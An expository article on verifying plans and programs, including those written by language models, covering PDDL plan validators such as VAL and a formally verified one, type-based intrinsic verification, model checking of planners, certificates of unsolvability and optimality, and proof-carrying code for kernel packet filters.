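# Intrinsic and External Verification of AI-Generated Plans and Programs

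## What it means to check a plan from outside or inside the code

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a planner takes a description of a situation and a goal and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other. The field goes back to the early 1970s and to STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which planned for a robot that had to rearrange objects and find its way around. Large language models now write both plans and computer programs. Anyone who acts on such a plan or runs such a program would like to know beforehand that it is correct.

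External verification uses a separate tool to accept or reject the plan or program. In intrinsic verification, the programmer writes the plan or program so that the code itself establishes its correctness, usually through its type, a label that records what an expression takes in and returns. Code whose types do not match does not compile, so it never runs. Both methods need a specification, a formal statement of what the plan or program must achieve or avoid, and neither protects against a specification that states the wrong requirements.

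### Three blocks and a robot hand

The usual example in planning is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand builds towers from blocks on a table. In *Proof-Carrying Plans* (2019), Schwaab, Komendantskaya and colleagues use a version with three blocks, a, b and c. They write it in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the field's standard notation, which splits a planning task into two descriptions.

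The domain model describes the facts and actions that are possible in a world. Blocksworld has five kinds of fact: the hand is empty (`handEmpty`), the hand is holding a block (`holding x`), a block is on the table (`onTable x`), a block is on another block (`on x y`), and a block is clear, with nothing on top of it (`clear x`). Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. Facts not listed in an action's effects stay the same. The problem description gives a starting state and a goal. Here, all three blocks start on the table, all are clear, and the hand is empty. The goal is a tower with a on b and b on c.

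A plan is a sequence of actions, and four are enough:

| Action | Must hold before | Becomes false | Becomes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pickup_from_table b` | `handEmpty`, `onTable b`, `clear b` | `handEmpty`, `onTable b` | `holding b` |
| `putdown_on_stack b c` | `clear c`, `holding b` | `clear c`, `holding b` | `handEmpty`, `on b c` |
| `pickup_from_table a` | `handEmpty`, `onTable a`, `clear a` | `handEmpty`, `onTable a` | `holding a` |
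| `putdown_on_stack a b` | `clear b`, `holding a` | `clear b`, `holding a` | `handEmpty`, `on a b` |

At the end, the true facts are `handEmpty`, `on a b`, `on b c`, `clear a` and `onTable c`, which include both parts of the goal. The order matters because if the hand puts a on b first, b is no longer clear and the hand cannot pick it up.

Even a model this small can contain a mistake. *Proof-Carrying Plans* (Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick, 2020), a sequel that shares its main title with the 2019 paper, gives `putdown_on_stack x y` the additional precondition that x and y must be different blocks. In this domain model, a block stays clear while the hand is holding it, so without the extra condition the hand could pick up b and put it down on b. A checker using the model without this condition would have to accept that plan, because it follows the model's rules.

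### Replaying a plan is easier than finding one

The table above is more or less what a plan validator computes. A plan validator is a program that takes a domain model, a problem and a plan, and decides whether the plan is executable and reaches the goal. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, put the underlying definition compactly. Let a state *s* list every fact together with whether it is true or false. An action *a* is applicable in *s* if its preconditions are all in *s*, that is, if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*. Its result is the state

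*s* ⊕ eff(*a*) = (*s* \ ¬eff(*a*)) ∪ eff(*a*),

where ¬eff(*a*) is the list of effects with every truth value reversed. In words: strike out whatever the effects contradict, then add the effects. The validator starts from the initial state, tests the first action's preconditions, computes the next state and carries on to the end of the plan, where it looks for the goal. It makes a single pass and never has to choose between alternatives.

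A planner does have to choose actions, and *n* facts allow 2ⁿ states. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete when the facts are a fixed, finite list, as they are in Blocksworld. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in it. The result holds even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects.

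A polynomial amount of memory is enough to decide whether a plan exists. To check whether a plan of at most *N* steps leads from one state to another, an algorithm can try every possible halfway state and run the same check on each half with *N*/2 steps. The nesting is only about log *N* deep, so the algorithm needs little memory, though it may run for an extremely long time. The problem is also as hard as any other that can be solved within polynomial memory, because actions can imitate the steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A planner that always answered correctly could therefore answer any question that such a machine can answer within that limit.

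Checking a plan is easy only relative to the plan's length, since the validator's work grows with that length and the shortest plan for a problem can be exponentially long. The hardness result is also about planning in general, and Blocksworld is easier. Bylander notes that one can always take every tower apart and then build the required ones from the table up. Finding the *shortest* Blocksworld plan, however, is NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method is fast on every case. Checking the actions in order shows whether a plan works, but not whether a shorter one exists.

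Negative claims like these can take a great deal of computation to settle. Edelkamp and colleagues looked at problems with six facts and actions limited to one precondition and one effect each. They found one whose shortest plan has 39 actions, which anyone could replay by hand in a few minutes. They ran a logic solver for about two weeks on one processor core to confirm that no problem of this type needs a longer plan.

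A validator is useful in practice because it can check a plan without regard to the planner's inner workings, whether the plan came from a search algorithm, a language model or a person guessing. This matters because planners are complicated programs built mainly for speed, and as of 2020, according to Hill and colleagues, nobody had fully verified a mainstream one.

### What a checker's approval is worth

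Four terms help in judging any checker, meaning any program whose acceptance of a plan, proof or other evidence people rely on.

A checker is *sound* if it never accepts anything incorrect, and *complete* if it accepts everything correct. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that rejects all input is sound. Completeness is often unattainable for richer specifications. *Lemmas and proofs by induction*, a tutorial chapter for the programming language and proof assistant F*, gives the example that the factorial of *x* is greater than 2 whenever *x* is greater than 2. F* rejects the bare assertion and needs a person to supply an argument by induction. A rejection can therefore mean either that the input is wrong or that it hasn't been shown to be correct, and a user has to know which. For the simple plans above, a validator can be both sound and complete, because one pass determines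 whether the plan is correct.

A *certificate* is evidence supplied with a result that lets someone else check the result without repeating the search. A plan is itself a certificate that the goal is reachable, but showing that a goal is unreachable requires a different kind of evidence.

The *trusted computing base* is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold. In the three-block example, it includes the validator, the domain model and problem description, the software that later turns each action name into movements of the hand, and the underlying hardware, but not the planner. Most disagreement about verification is about what else can be removed from the trusted computing base, and with what trade-offs.

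### The contrast of 2019

Schwaab and colleagues wanted to close the gap between a plan and the code that carries it out. A planner produces its plan in a declarative language, which states what is wanted, and another program then interprets the plan or compiles it into executable code. They proposed representing the plan as an executable function in Agda, a programming language whose types are expressive enough to state a planning problem. Earlier work on verifying planning domains used tools separate from the code that implements the plan, including model checkers (programs that explore all the states a system can reach), automated provers and the plan validator VAL. Schwaab and colleagues described their approach, in which the check happens within that code, as "intrinsic, rather than external verification", and presented the two approaches as complementary.

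They claimed that types give a planner certificates of correctness that people can inspect, and that types connect the plan directly to the type theory of the language that implements it, which gives "a convenient path to compiler verification". The method does produce certificates, but they are hard to inspect. Even for the four-action plan, the evidence fills most of a page with nested markers for positions in lists of facts. It makes more sense to rerun the type checker and spend the time reading the statement being proved. The paper offers a path to compiler verification but does not verify a compiler.

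### Propositions as types

A type can serve as a specification because of the Curry–Howard correspondence, also known as propositions as types. Every proposition corresponds to a type, and every proof of it corresponds to a program of that type. Wadler (2015), in *Propositions as Types*, traces the idea to an observation the logician Haskell Curry made in 1934, which William Howard extended in a manuscript that circulated from 1969.

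Wadler's example is about as small as they come. Take the proposition "if B and A hold, then A and B hold". To prove "B and A" is to have a proof of B and a proof of A, so such a proof is a pair. To prove an "if … then" is to have a method that turns any proof of the first part into a proof of the second, so such a proof is a function. The whole proof is then a function that swaps the members of a pair:

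swap(*z*) = (second(*z*), first(*z*)), with type (B × A) → (A × B).

Since *z* is a pair of type B × A, the type checker infers that second(*z*) is an A and first(*z*) is a B, so the result has the required type, A × B. If a programmer forgets to swap and returns *z* unchanged, the types do not match and the checker rejects the function. But this protection depends on how specific the type is. If A and B are both the type of whole numbers, then B × A and A × B are the same type, and the checker accepts the function without the swap.

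Howard's paper also pointed to a remedy, types that can refer to values, which programmers now call dependent types. F*'s *Representing Data, Proofs, and Computations with Inductive Types* defines a type `vec a n` of lists with exactly *n* elements. A programmer can then state in a function's type that it joins two lists of lengths *m* and *n* into one of length *m* + *n*, and a version that drops an element will not compile. For plans, Schwaab and colleagues use a type of the form "initial state ⇝ goal". The four-action plan has the type with seven starting facts as its initial state and `on a b` and `on b c` as its goal, if a derivation by their typing rules connects the two.

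### Evidence, checker and running code

"Intrinsic", as described here, covers where the evidence is kept, who checks it, and whether the checked object is the one that runs. A method can be intrinsic in one of these respects but not another, as happens in the 2019 paper itself.

In the Agda code, `plan1` is a sequence of four action names followed by `halt`. The proof that it works is a separate object, `Derivation`, whose type mentions `plan1`. Without the derivation, `plan1` would still have type `Plan`, and the function that executes plans accepts any value of that type, including a plan to pick up b from underneath a. The proof is therefore in the same file and language as the plan but is not part of it, and the executing function's type does not require it.

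Agda's type checker does the checking, and it is a large program that other people wrote, as separate from the plan as any validator. Soundness therefore still depends on a tool, but checking is part of compiling, which is more convenient for the user and harder to skip. It also matters whose machine runs the tool. In proof-carrying code, the 1990s technique behind the paper's title, the recipient of a program checks it and doesn't have to trust the supplier's claims about it.

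The strongest argument for the intrinsic approach is that, in Agda, the executing function evaluates the same plan that appears in the proof. An external validator, by contrast, checks a text file that a different program must then read and act on, perhaps wrongly. But evaluating the Agda plan only produces an edited list of facts, so somebody must still connect `pickup_from_table b` to motors to move a real gripper. Hill and colleagues extract their Agda code to Haskell or to binary files that could run on a robot, but a Haskell compiler does not check Agda's proofs again. Similarly, F* translates its programs to OCaml, F#, C or Wasm for execution. In both cases, type checking covers only the source, so the translator becomes part of the trusted computing base.

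Both methods rely on the domain model being correct. If the model allows a block to rest on itself, a plan that puts a block on itself will type-check against a type built from that model.

### Two other meanings of "intrinsic"

Type theorists had been using "intrinsic" in a narrower sense. In the F* tutorial, a proof is *intrinsic* if the programmer writes the property into the function's own type, and *extrinsic* if the programmer states it afterwards as a separate lemma. For example, a programmer can define a function that joins lists with the length guarantee in its type, or define it without the guarantee and prove that later. The same checker handles both, so the choice is largely a matter of taste and convenience. An exception is the claim that reversing a list twice restores it. F* cannot prove this as part of the type of `reverse`, because the proof takes two separate inductions,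 so the tutorial has to use lemmas.

*Formalise Your Type System, Intrinsically* (Xue, 2023) draws a related distinction between ways of defining whole languages. In the extrinsic style, terms exist first and separate rules may assign types to them, while in the intrinsic style a term without a type is meaningless. By this standard, the plans of Schwaab and colleagues (2019) are extrinsic, because `plan1` exists on its own and the derivation gives it a type afterwards. Their claim is not mistaken, since they were contrasting their approach with outside tools, but a reader who comes from type theory could easily take it for a stronger one.

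Research on language models uses "intrinsic" differently. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) use "intrinsic self-correction" to mean that a model revises its own answer without external or human feedback. This involves no types or proofs. In the 2019 paper the intrinsic method is the more rigorous one, whereas *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026), summarising earlier work on planning, contrasts "intrinsic self-critique", which can make plans worse, with a "sound external verifier", which accounts for the gains. Later results are more favourable to self-correction, and in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) find it most dependable on problems whose answers are easy to check. But a model's judgement of its own plan still carries no guarantee of soundness. In *Enhancing LLM Planning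 Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had models criticise their own Blocksworld plans without a verifier, but still used VAL to count how many of the final plans were correct.

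## VAL and formally verified plan validators

VAL began as a tool for checking the more than 5,000 plans that entrants produced in the third International Planning Competition in 2002. The organisers had also defined the exact meaning of the competition's language, PDDL2.1. Howey and Long (2003), in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*, trace VAL to that definition, since a program can check plans only once people agree on what a valid plan is. VAL has been the field's reference validator ever since. The organisers of the 2014 competition used version 4.2.09, according to the International Planning Competition's *Demo problems* (2014) page, and planning researchers were still using VAL to check their results in 2026.

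### A run by hand

VAL reads the domain model, the problem and the plan from three text files, parses them, and checks their syntax and types. It then grounds the plan's first action. For the line `pickup_from_table b`, VAL takes the general action `pickup_from_table x` from the domain model and replaces x with b in every precondition and effect. VAL then replays the plan line by line, testing each action's preconditions and applying its effects, and tests the goal at the end.

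On the four-action Blocksworld plan, which puts b on c and then a on b, every precondition holds and the facts change as follows:

| After | Facts that are true |
|---|---|
| the start | `handEmpty`; `onTable` a, b, c; `clear` a, b, c |
| `pickup_from_table b` | `holding b`; `onTable` a, c; `clear` a, b, c |
| `putdown_on_stack b c` | `handEmpty`; `on b c`; `onTable` a, c; `clear` a, b |
| `pickup_from_table a` | `holding a`; `on b c`; `onTable c`; `clear` a, b |
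| `putdown_on_stack a b` | `handEmpty`; `on a b`; `on b c`; `onTable c`; `clear a` |

The last row contains both parts of the goal, so VAL accepts the plan.

If the second and third actions are swapped, the hand picks up b, then a, and only then starts stacking. The first action is valid, but VAL rejects the plan at the second because it requires `handEmpty`, which is false while the hand is holding b. The goal test alone would miss this error. Applying the four sets of effects in the swapped order, without checking preconditions, gives exactly the final facts in the last row of the table, even though the robot would have had to hold two blocks at once.

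A validator that can identify the failing step also helps people who write plans themselves. In *Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations*, Howey, Long and Fox describe using VAL in a tool that helps people build plans for space missions.

### A validator with a proof

VAL is written in C++ with many optimisations, which make it hard to see whether the code matches the definition of PDDL. Patrik Haslum wrote a second validator, INVAL, in Common Lisp, aiming to follow the definition more closely. INVAL's documentation describes VAL as a great tool that has bugs "like all software", and offers INVAL as a complement. Agreement between the two validators gives some reassurance, but both could be based on the same misunderstanding of the definition, and INVAL is much slower.

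In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) defined the meaning of a large part of PDDL in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a small kernel checks every proof step. They then wrote an efficient validator as a separate program and proved that it agrees with the definition on every input.

The definition reads much like the one in a textbook, and an action changes a state by the usual STRIPS rule. A sequence of actions leads from *M* to *M*′ if the first action's preconditions hold in *M* and the remaining actions lead from the resulting state to *M*′; the empty sequence leads from *M* only to *M*. A plan is valid if there is some *M*′ such that the plan leads from the initial state to *M*′, and *M*′ satisfies the goal. Abdulaziz and Lammich counted the lines that each tool spends on the same notions:

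| Notion | VAL | INVAL | Isabelle/HOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying an action | 75 | 23 | 3 |
| Action's preconditions hold | 67 | 69 | 15 |
| Action instance is well formed | 87 | 77 | 25 |
| Plan is valid | 224 | 163 | 50 |

They call these figures only indicative, because the tools support different features. Still, the difference matters to anyone who wants to read the definition and check whether it is right.

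A computer cannot run "there is some *M*′", nor can it run statements about abstract sets, so the definition is not yet a validator. Abdulaziz and Lammich got from one to the other in two stages. They first replaced each abstract notion with an algorithm. For example, the definition asks whether one type lies above another anywhere in the type hierarchy, and the program answers with a depth-first search. They then replaced the mathematical sets with fast data structures such as balanced trees. They proved at each stage that the answers stay the same, and arrived at this theorem:

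check_plan(*P*, *π*) succeeds if and only if *P* is a well-formed problem and *π* is a valid plan for *P*.

The "only if" half is soundness and the "if" half is completeness. Isabelle then generates a Standard ML program from the verified algorithm.

A person still has to judge whether the definition on the right-hand side of the theorem is correct. To help, Abdulaziz and Lammich proved some properties that a correct definition should have, such as that a well-typed plan never leads to a state with undeclared facts or wrongly typed objects. They also proved that their definition matches an independent account of STRIPS by the logician Vladimir Lifschitz. These proofs are sanity checks, and people must also read the statements of the theorems they prove.

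### What the comparison turned up

Abdulaziz and Lammich ran all three validators on plans for problems from 27 competition domains. The verified one was about as fast as VAL on most of them. Over 406 plans in a logistics domain, its slowest run took 0.024 seconds, against 0.048 for VAL and 0.36 for INVAL. It did worst in the nomystery domain, where its slowest run took 5 seconds, against 0.6 for VAL and 50 for INVAL. But VAL validated only 37 of the 50 plans there, so its 0.6 seconds may leave out the slowest ones.

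VAL crashed on the other 13, and on 111 instances in total across seven domains. These crashes are failures of completeness, so they are inconvenient but do not lead anyone to trust a bad plan.

The more serious bug, which did not show up on the competition problems, was that VAL could confuse two different facts when it tested preconditions. For example, if a domain has a predicate `P` and objects named `OA`, `OB`, `O` and `AOB`, an action that needs `(P OA OB)` would pass in a state that contained only `(P O AOB)`. VAL presumably treated these facts as the same because both read `POAOB` without the spaces. Abdulaziz and Lammich used this bug to construct invalid plans that VAL accepts, so VAL was unsound. They also found that VAL sometimes rejects a valid plan containing an action without preconditions, and that INVAL can run forever if the type hierarchy contains a cycle.

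Only an unlucky choice of names triggers the unsound behaviour, and these tests give no reason to think that a competition result was wrong. The unsoundness matters more when nobody inspects the plans afterwards. *ProtoReasoning* (2025), for instance, counts any plan that passes VAL as a correct answer in ordinary plan-generation tasks for language models.

In one case, VAL and INVAL accepted a woodworking problem with an empty list of objects, but the verified validator rejected it because the grammar that Abdulaziz and Lammich had followed requires at least one object. This disagreement came from different readings of the language rather than a bug, and a proof cannot determine which reading is correct.

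The parser and the command-line interface also remain in the trusted computing base, along with Isabelle, its code generator and the Standard ML compiler. If the parser dropped a precondition, the verified part would correctly validate the plan against the wrong problem. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) addresses a similar gap for a checker written in the proof assistant Lean. Its soundness theorem states that if the checker accepts a plan for the translated problem, the corresponding PDDL plan solves the original one. The argument relies on the translation matching objects and actions one to one, so the translation code still has to be correct.

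### Actions that take time

In temporal planning, actions have durations and can overlap. Each action has an instantaneous start and end, and may have a condition that must hold in between. For example, a lift's door must stay closed while the lift moves. Two instantaneous events may happen at the same time only if they do not interfere, meaning that neither changes a fact the other's preconditions mention and neither adds a fact the other deletes.

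*Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) extended the Isabelle work to temporal plans. The original definition of PDDL2.1 describes validity through a procedure that turns each action with a duration into a start, an end and a series of dummy actions that test the condition in between. Abdulaziz and Koller thought this too close to an algorithm to serve as a definition. They wrote a shorter definition based on the state at each moment when an action starts or ends, and proved it equivalent to a slightly generalised version of the procedure.

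Their validator gave the same verdict as VAL in every test on the 2014 competition's domains. It was always slower, partly because it uses exact arithmetic on fractions, but it never took more than a second. VAL instead requires the user to set a tolerance, the minimum gap between interfering events, and rejects valid plans if the tolerance is too high.

### Checking every plan a model allows

All these validators check plans against a domain model without checking that the model itself is correct. Yet the organisers of a 2005 workshop at ICAPS, the planning field's main conference, wrote in their preface that experience had shown that most errors were in domain models. To find such an error, somebody has to look at the plans the model permits and notice one that it should not permit.

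Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had been manually testing ASPEN, the planner aboard the Earth Observer 1 satellite, by giving it various goals and reading the roughly 100 plans it produced. In *Model Checking Artificial Intelligence Based Planners*, Smith, Holzmann and colleagues (2005) proposed using SPIN, a model checker for concurrent processes. Havelund, Groce and colleagues (2009) then built a tool to translate ASPEN's models into SPIN's language, Promela, which they described in *Automated Testing of Planning Models*.

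Each activity in the model becomes a process with two indivisible steps, one for its start and one for its end. A step waits until its conditions hold and then updates the shared variables, such as the battery level. SPIN explores the orders in which the steps can happen. To look for a plan, the user uses SPIN to check the claim that no run reaches the goal, and any counterexample is a plan.

Havelund and colleagues illustrate this with a rover that drills, transmits its results and recharges. Its power starts at 75 units and must never drop below 10. Drilling uses 70 units, transmission uses 30, and each charge adds 25.

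They first used SPIN to check that no run ends in a transmission, and it found a counterexample in which the rover transmits before drilling. A validator would have accepted this plan, because the model did not require any data in the buffer. After they added that requirement and repeated the check, SPIN found no run ending in a transmission. The rover had 75 + 25 = 100 units to spend and needed all of them, which would have left it at 0. When they set the starting level to 85 and used a larger battery, SPIN found the intended plan. Finally, they searched for a run in which the rover transmits without drilling first, and SPIN found none.

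The result "no run exists" was bad when the query described the mission and good when it described a mistake, but SPIN's output is the same in both cases. Someone who knows the rover's purpose therefore has to write the queries and interpret the answers, whereas a validator needs only the goal already in the problem file.

When a model checker covers every plan, its work grows with everything the system could do, not just with the length of one plan. The Earth Observer 1 model had about 7,300 lines and well over 100 activities. Its designers worried that two instruments might read from and write to the onboard recorder at the same time. SPIN found no such conflict among 2.5 billion states, in a search that took 2.6 days on one processor or 8 hours on eight. But Havelund and colleagues had to use a memory-saving mode that can skip states, so the search was not exhaustive. The 2005 abstract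 describes a method that "guarantees" properties of possible plans, but the later paper claims only high probability for this full-sized model.

The translation leaves out durations, real numbers and priorities, and users must rewrite by hand any C++ functions that the model calls. SPIN's result therefore applies to the Promela version, and ASPEN might behave differently.

### Evidence that no plan exists

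When SPIN finds no plan, there is nothing to replay, so the user has to trust SPIN. A certificate that no plan exists would have to rule out every possible plan, which a list of actions cannot do.

The usual form is an invariant. In Blocksworld again, suppose the impossible goal is that the hand holds a and b at once. The invariant is that exactly one of these is true: the hand is empty, it is holding a, it is holding b, or it is holding c. This is true at the start. Picking up a block requires an empty hand and replaces `handEmpty` with one `holding` fact, and putting a block down does the reverse, so no action can break the invariant. The goal contradicts it, so no plan of any length works. A checker can confirm this without a search by testing the invariant against the start, each action and the goal.

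Invariants are not always so short. For most kinds of planning, certificates that no plan exists can be exponentially long in the worst case, unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are equal, which most researchers believe they are not.

In *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) produce evidence that a temporal problem is unsolvable without modifying a planner. Their program translates the problem into a network of timed automata, which are finite-state machines with clocks. An ordinary model checker, TChecker, explores the network and outputs a certificate that no run reaches the goal. A certificate checker that earlier researchers had verified in Isabelle then checks the certificate, so users don't have to trust TChecker, which is fast but complicated.

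The result depends on the translation, which Wang and Abdulaziz verified. They proved that every valid plan corresponds to a run of the network that reaches the goal, so if no such run exists, there is no plan. The converse does not hold, because the network tests numeric conditions only at an action's start and end and may allow runs that match no valid plan. In such cases the system can fail to prove that a problem is unsolvable, but it will not call a solvable problem unsolvable.

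The remaining trusted parts are the PDDL parser, Isabelle's kernel and code generator, the compiler, the runtime and hardware, and an unverified program that grounds the actions. Grounding is a bigger risk here than in plan validation. A validator grounds only the actions in the plan, and omitting one would at worst make it reject a valid plan. If Wang and Abdulaziz's grounder omitted an action, the system could wrongly certify that no plan exists if reaching the goal required that action.

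The system proved 75 of 397 unsolvable benchmark problems to be unsolvable. It ran out of time on 176, ran out of memory on 135, and gave no verdict on 11. Of the unverified tools in the comparison, nuXmv did best, proving 146 unsolvable, while UPPAAL proved 66.

The Isabelle development is 43,000 lines long. Wang and Abdulaziz revised it after its first release in October 2025, and AI models wrote more than 99% of the 15,800 lines that added numeric quantities. Isabelle's kernel checks the proofs regardless of who wrote them, but people still need to read the definitions.

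### Evidence that no cheaper plan exists

A claim that a plan is optimal is also a claim about all plans. For the four-action Blocksworld plan, an invariant can show that three actions are too few if it includes the number of actions taken so far. Each state gets a score of 2 for each of the two goal facts still missing, minus 1 if the hand is holding a block. The score starts at 4. Picking up a block lowers it by at most 1. Putting one down also lowers it by at most 1, because supplying a missing goal fact subtracts 2 and emptying the hand adds 1. So the number of actions taken plus the score never falls below 4. At the goal the score is at most 0, so reaching it takes at least four actions.

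In *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025), Dold, Helmert and colleagues turned this kind of argument into a certificate that a planner writes as it searches. The certificate describes a set of state-cost pairs and includes proofs that the set contains the initial state at cost 0, that no action leads out of it within the cost limit, and that it contains no goal state below the claimed cost. VeriPB, an existing proof checker, can check these proofs, which consist of inequalities over 0-1 variables.

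Dold and colleagues show how to get such certificates from A*, the standard search method for optimal planning. A* relies on a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining cost that must never be too high. A* logs each state it has processed, along with its cost. For each state still waiting to be processed, the heuristic supplies a proof that the goal cannot be reached from there within the cost limit. By their analysis, the logging slows the search by only a constant factor, as long as producing the proofs also slows the heuristic by only a constant factor. A mistake in the planner cannot produce a false verdict, because the verifier relies only on the rules of the proof system.

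VAL still confirms that the plan works and computes its cost, and the second verifier confirms that no valid plan has a lower cost. If VAL wrongly accepted an invalid plan of cost 4, a correct proof that no valid plan has a cost below 4 would make that plan look optimal, even if the lowest-cost valid plan had a cost of 6.

Certificates like these are specific to one problem. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) instead proves a heuristic correct once for a whole domain. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, writes the heuristic in Lean, together with a proof that its value is 0 at every goal and that no action lowers it by more than that action's cost. For a lift with passengers, the heuristic counts two actions for each passenger still waiting, one for each passenger aboard, and one for each floor the lift still has to visit. Lean's kernel checks the proof, and a separate program rejects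 any submission that adds axioms or skips proof steps.

This worked in all thirteen domains they tried, at an average cost of $17.30 per domain. The resulting planner solved 348 of 1,170 test problems, while Scorpion, a leading optimal planner without such proofs, solved 272. The planner runs the same Lean heuristic function that appears in the theorem, so this part of the checking is intrinsic. Pereira and colleagues still ran VAL on every plan, and it accepted them all. They note that the proofs do not cover Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime, the PDDL parser, or their Lean definition of PDDL. The guarantee also does not cover reports that a problem has no plan.

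Each proof depends on assumptions about the domain, for instance that no two blocks sit directly on the same block. PDDL does not enforce these assumptions, so the planner checks them before each search and does not use the heuristic if one fails. This happened in three of the 1,170 test problems. The checks also exposed a mistake in a training problem from the 2023 competition in which robots paint floor tiles. The starting state listed a tile as clear although a robot was on it, so a second robot could have moved onto the same tile in a formally valid plan. The organisers have since corrected the file.

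## Proof-carrying code for packet filters and kernel extensions

A plan validator checks a text file, and another program still has to carry out the plan. Proof-carrying code moves the check to the machine code that the processor will execute. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, designed it for the kernel of an operating system, the core program that can read and write all of the computer's memory. (The proof kernel of a proof assistant is something else.)

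Some applications need to run their own code inside the kernel. A packet filter, for example, examines each arriving network packet and decides whether an application should receive it. It has to be fast because it runs so often, but a faulty or malicious filter could overwrite anything in memory. The standard solution at the time was to interpret the filter and check each memory access as it happened. Necula and Lee wanted to do all the checking once, before the code runs.

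### A policy, a condition and a proof

Their scheme has four steps:

1. The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy. It contains a precondition (what the kernel guarantees when it calls the code), a set of axioms and inference rules, and a program called a verification-condition generator.
2. The producer runs the generator on the finished machine code. The output is a verification condition, a formula whose truth guarantees that the code never violates the policy.
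3. The producer proves the formula and sends the code and the proof together in one file.
4. The kernel runs the generator on the code it has received and checks that the enclosed proof establishes the resulting formula. If it does, the kernel runs the code without monitoring it.

The recipient recomputes the condition, so the producer cannot substitute an easier one. A year later, Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* presented the scheme for any host that receives programs from an untrusted source.

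Necula and Lee defined safety using an idealised DEC Alpha processor that checks every memory read and write, and gets stuck if the address is forbidden. A program is safe if it never causes this processor to get stuck. The real Alpha has no such checks, but a program proven to pass all of them behaves the same on both processors.

Necula and Lee wrote the proofs in the Edinburgh Logical Framework (LF), a language with dependent types, so the recipient checks a proof by type-checking it. Their type checker was about five pages of C.

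### From one store to its condition

In Necula and Lee's small example, the kernel keeps a table with one entry for each process. An entry has two words, a tag and a data word 8 bytes after it. A process may install code that reads its own entry, and the code may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. The kernel puts the tag's address in register r0 before it calls the code. The precondition is

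rd(r0) ∧ rd(r0 + 8) ∧ (mem[r0] ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 + 8)),

where rd(*a*) means that address *a* is safe to read, wr(*a*) that it is safe to write, and mem[*a*] is the word stored there. It also guarantees that r0 holds a valid 64-bit number.

The program adds 1 to the data word if the tag allows it. The generator starts at the end and works backwards. A store or load adds a requirement that its address be safe. An instruction that changes a register replaces that register in the condition with its new value, and a branch limits the condition to the cases in which execution goes that way. For the single store on line 6, this gives:

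| Line | Instruction | Condition just before it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | store r0 at address r1 | wr(r1) |
| 5 | skip line 6 if r2 = 0 | r2 ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1) |
| 4 | add 1 to r0 | r2 ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1) |
| 3 | load r2 from address r1 − 8 | mem[r1 − 8] ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1) |
| 2 | load r0 from address r0 + 8 | mem[r1 − 8] ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1) |
| 1 | set r1 to r0 + 8 | mem[r0 + 8 − 8] ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 + 8) |

The bottom row is the last part of the precondition, except that it has r0 + 8 − 8 in place of r0. The proof needs a rule of arithmetic to reduce r0 + 8 − 8 to r0. Sums on this machine wrap around at 2⁶⁴, so the rule applies only to valid 64-bit numbers, which is why the precondition includes a condition about them. The two loads add the requirements rd(r0 + 8) and rd(r0 + 8 − 8), and the same rule reduces the second to rd(r0). Necula and Lee's prover found the whole proof automatically, and checking it took 1.4 milliseconds.

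### Four packet filters

For packet filters, the policy lets the code read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forwards, so every filter terminates. Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in assembly language:

| Filter accepts | Instructions | File size (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
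| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times the size of the code. The rest of each file was a table the recipient used to reconstruct the proof.

Necula and Lee then timed their four filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy university network. The BSD Packet Filter, the interpreter in use at the time, was about ten times slower. Filters written in a safe subset of Modula-3 were also slower, partly because they were compiled, while Necula and Lee's were hand-tuned assembly. The fairest way to measure how much run-time checks slow a filter is to use software fault isolation, which inserts the checks into existing machine code. Necula and Lee's filters ran about 25% faster without these checks than with them.

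Because the proof must be checked before the filter runs, proof-carrying code saves time overall only after the filter has processed enough packets. The TCP filter reached that point after 1,200 packets when compared with the interpreter and after 28,000 when compared with software fault isolation. At the network's rate of about 1,000 packets per second, 28,000 packets arrive in roughly half a minute.

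Finding the proofs was the harder part. Necula and Lee's prover took 5 to 10 seconds per filter when it succeeded unaided, but sometimes a programmer had to supply facts about arithmetic. The filters had no loops. A loop needs an invariant that holds on every pass, and their system could not find one. They wrote the invariant by hand for a 39-instruction checksum routine. The resulting proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check, and the code ran twice as fast as the operating system's C version. They considered invariants the main obstacle to automatic proof for general assembly programs. Proofs could also become exponentially large for programs with long runs of conditionals, although none of theirs did.

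### What tampering can and cannot achieve

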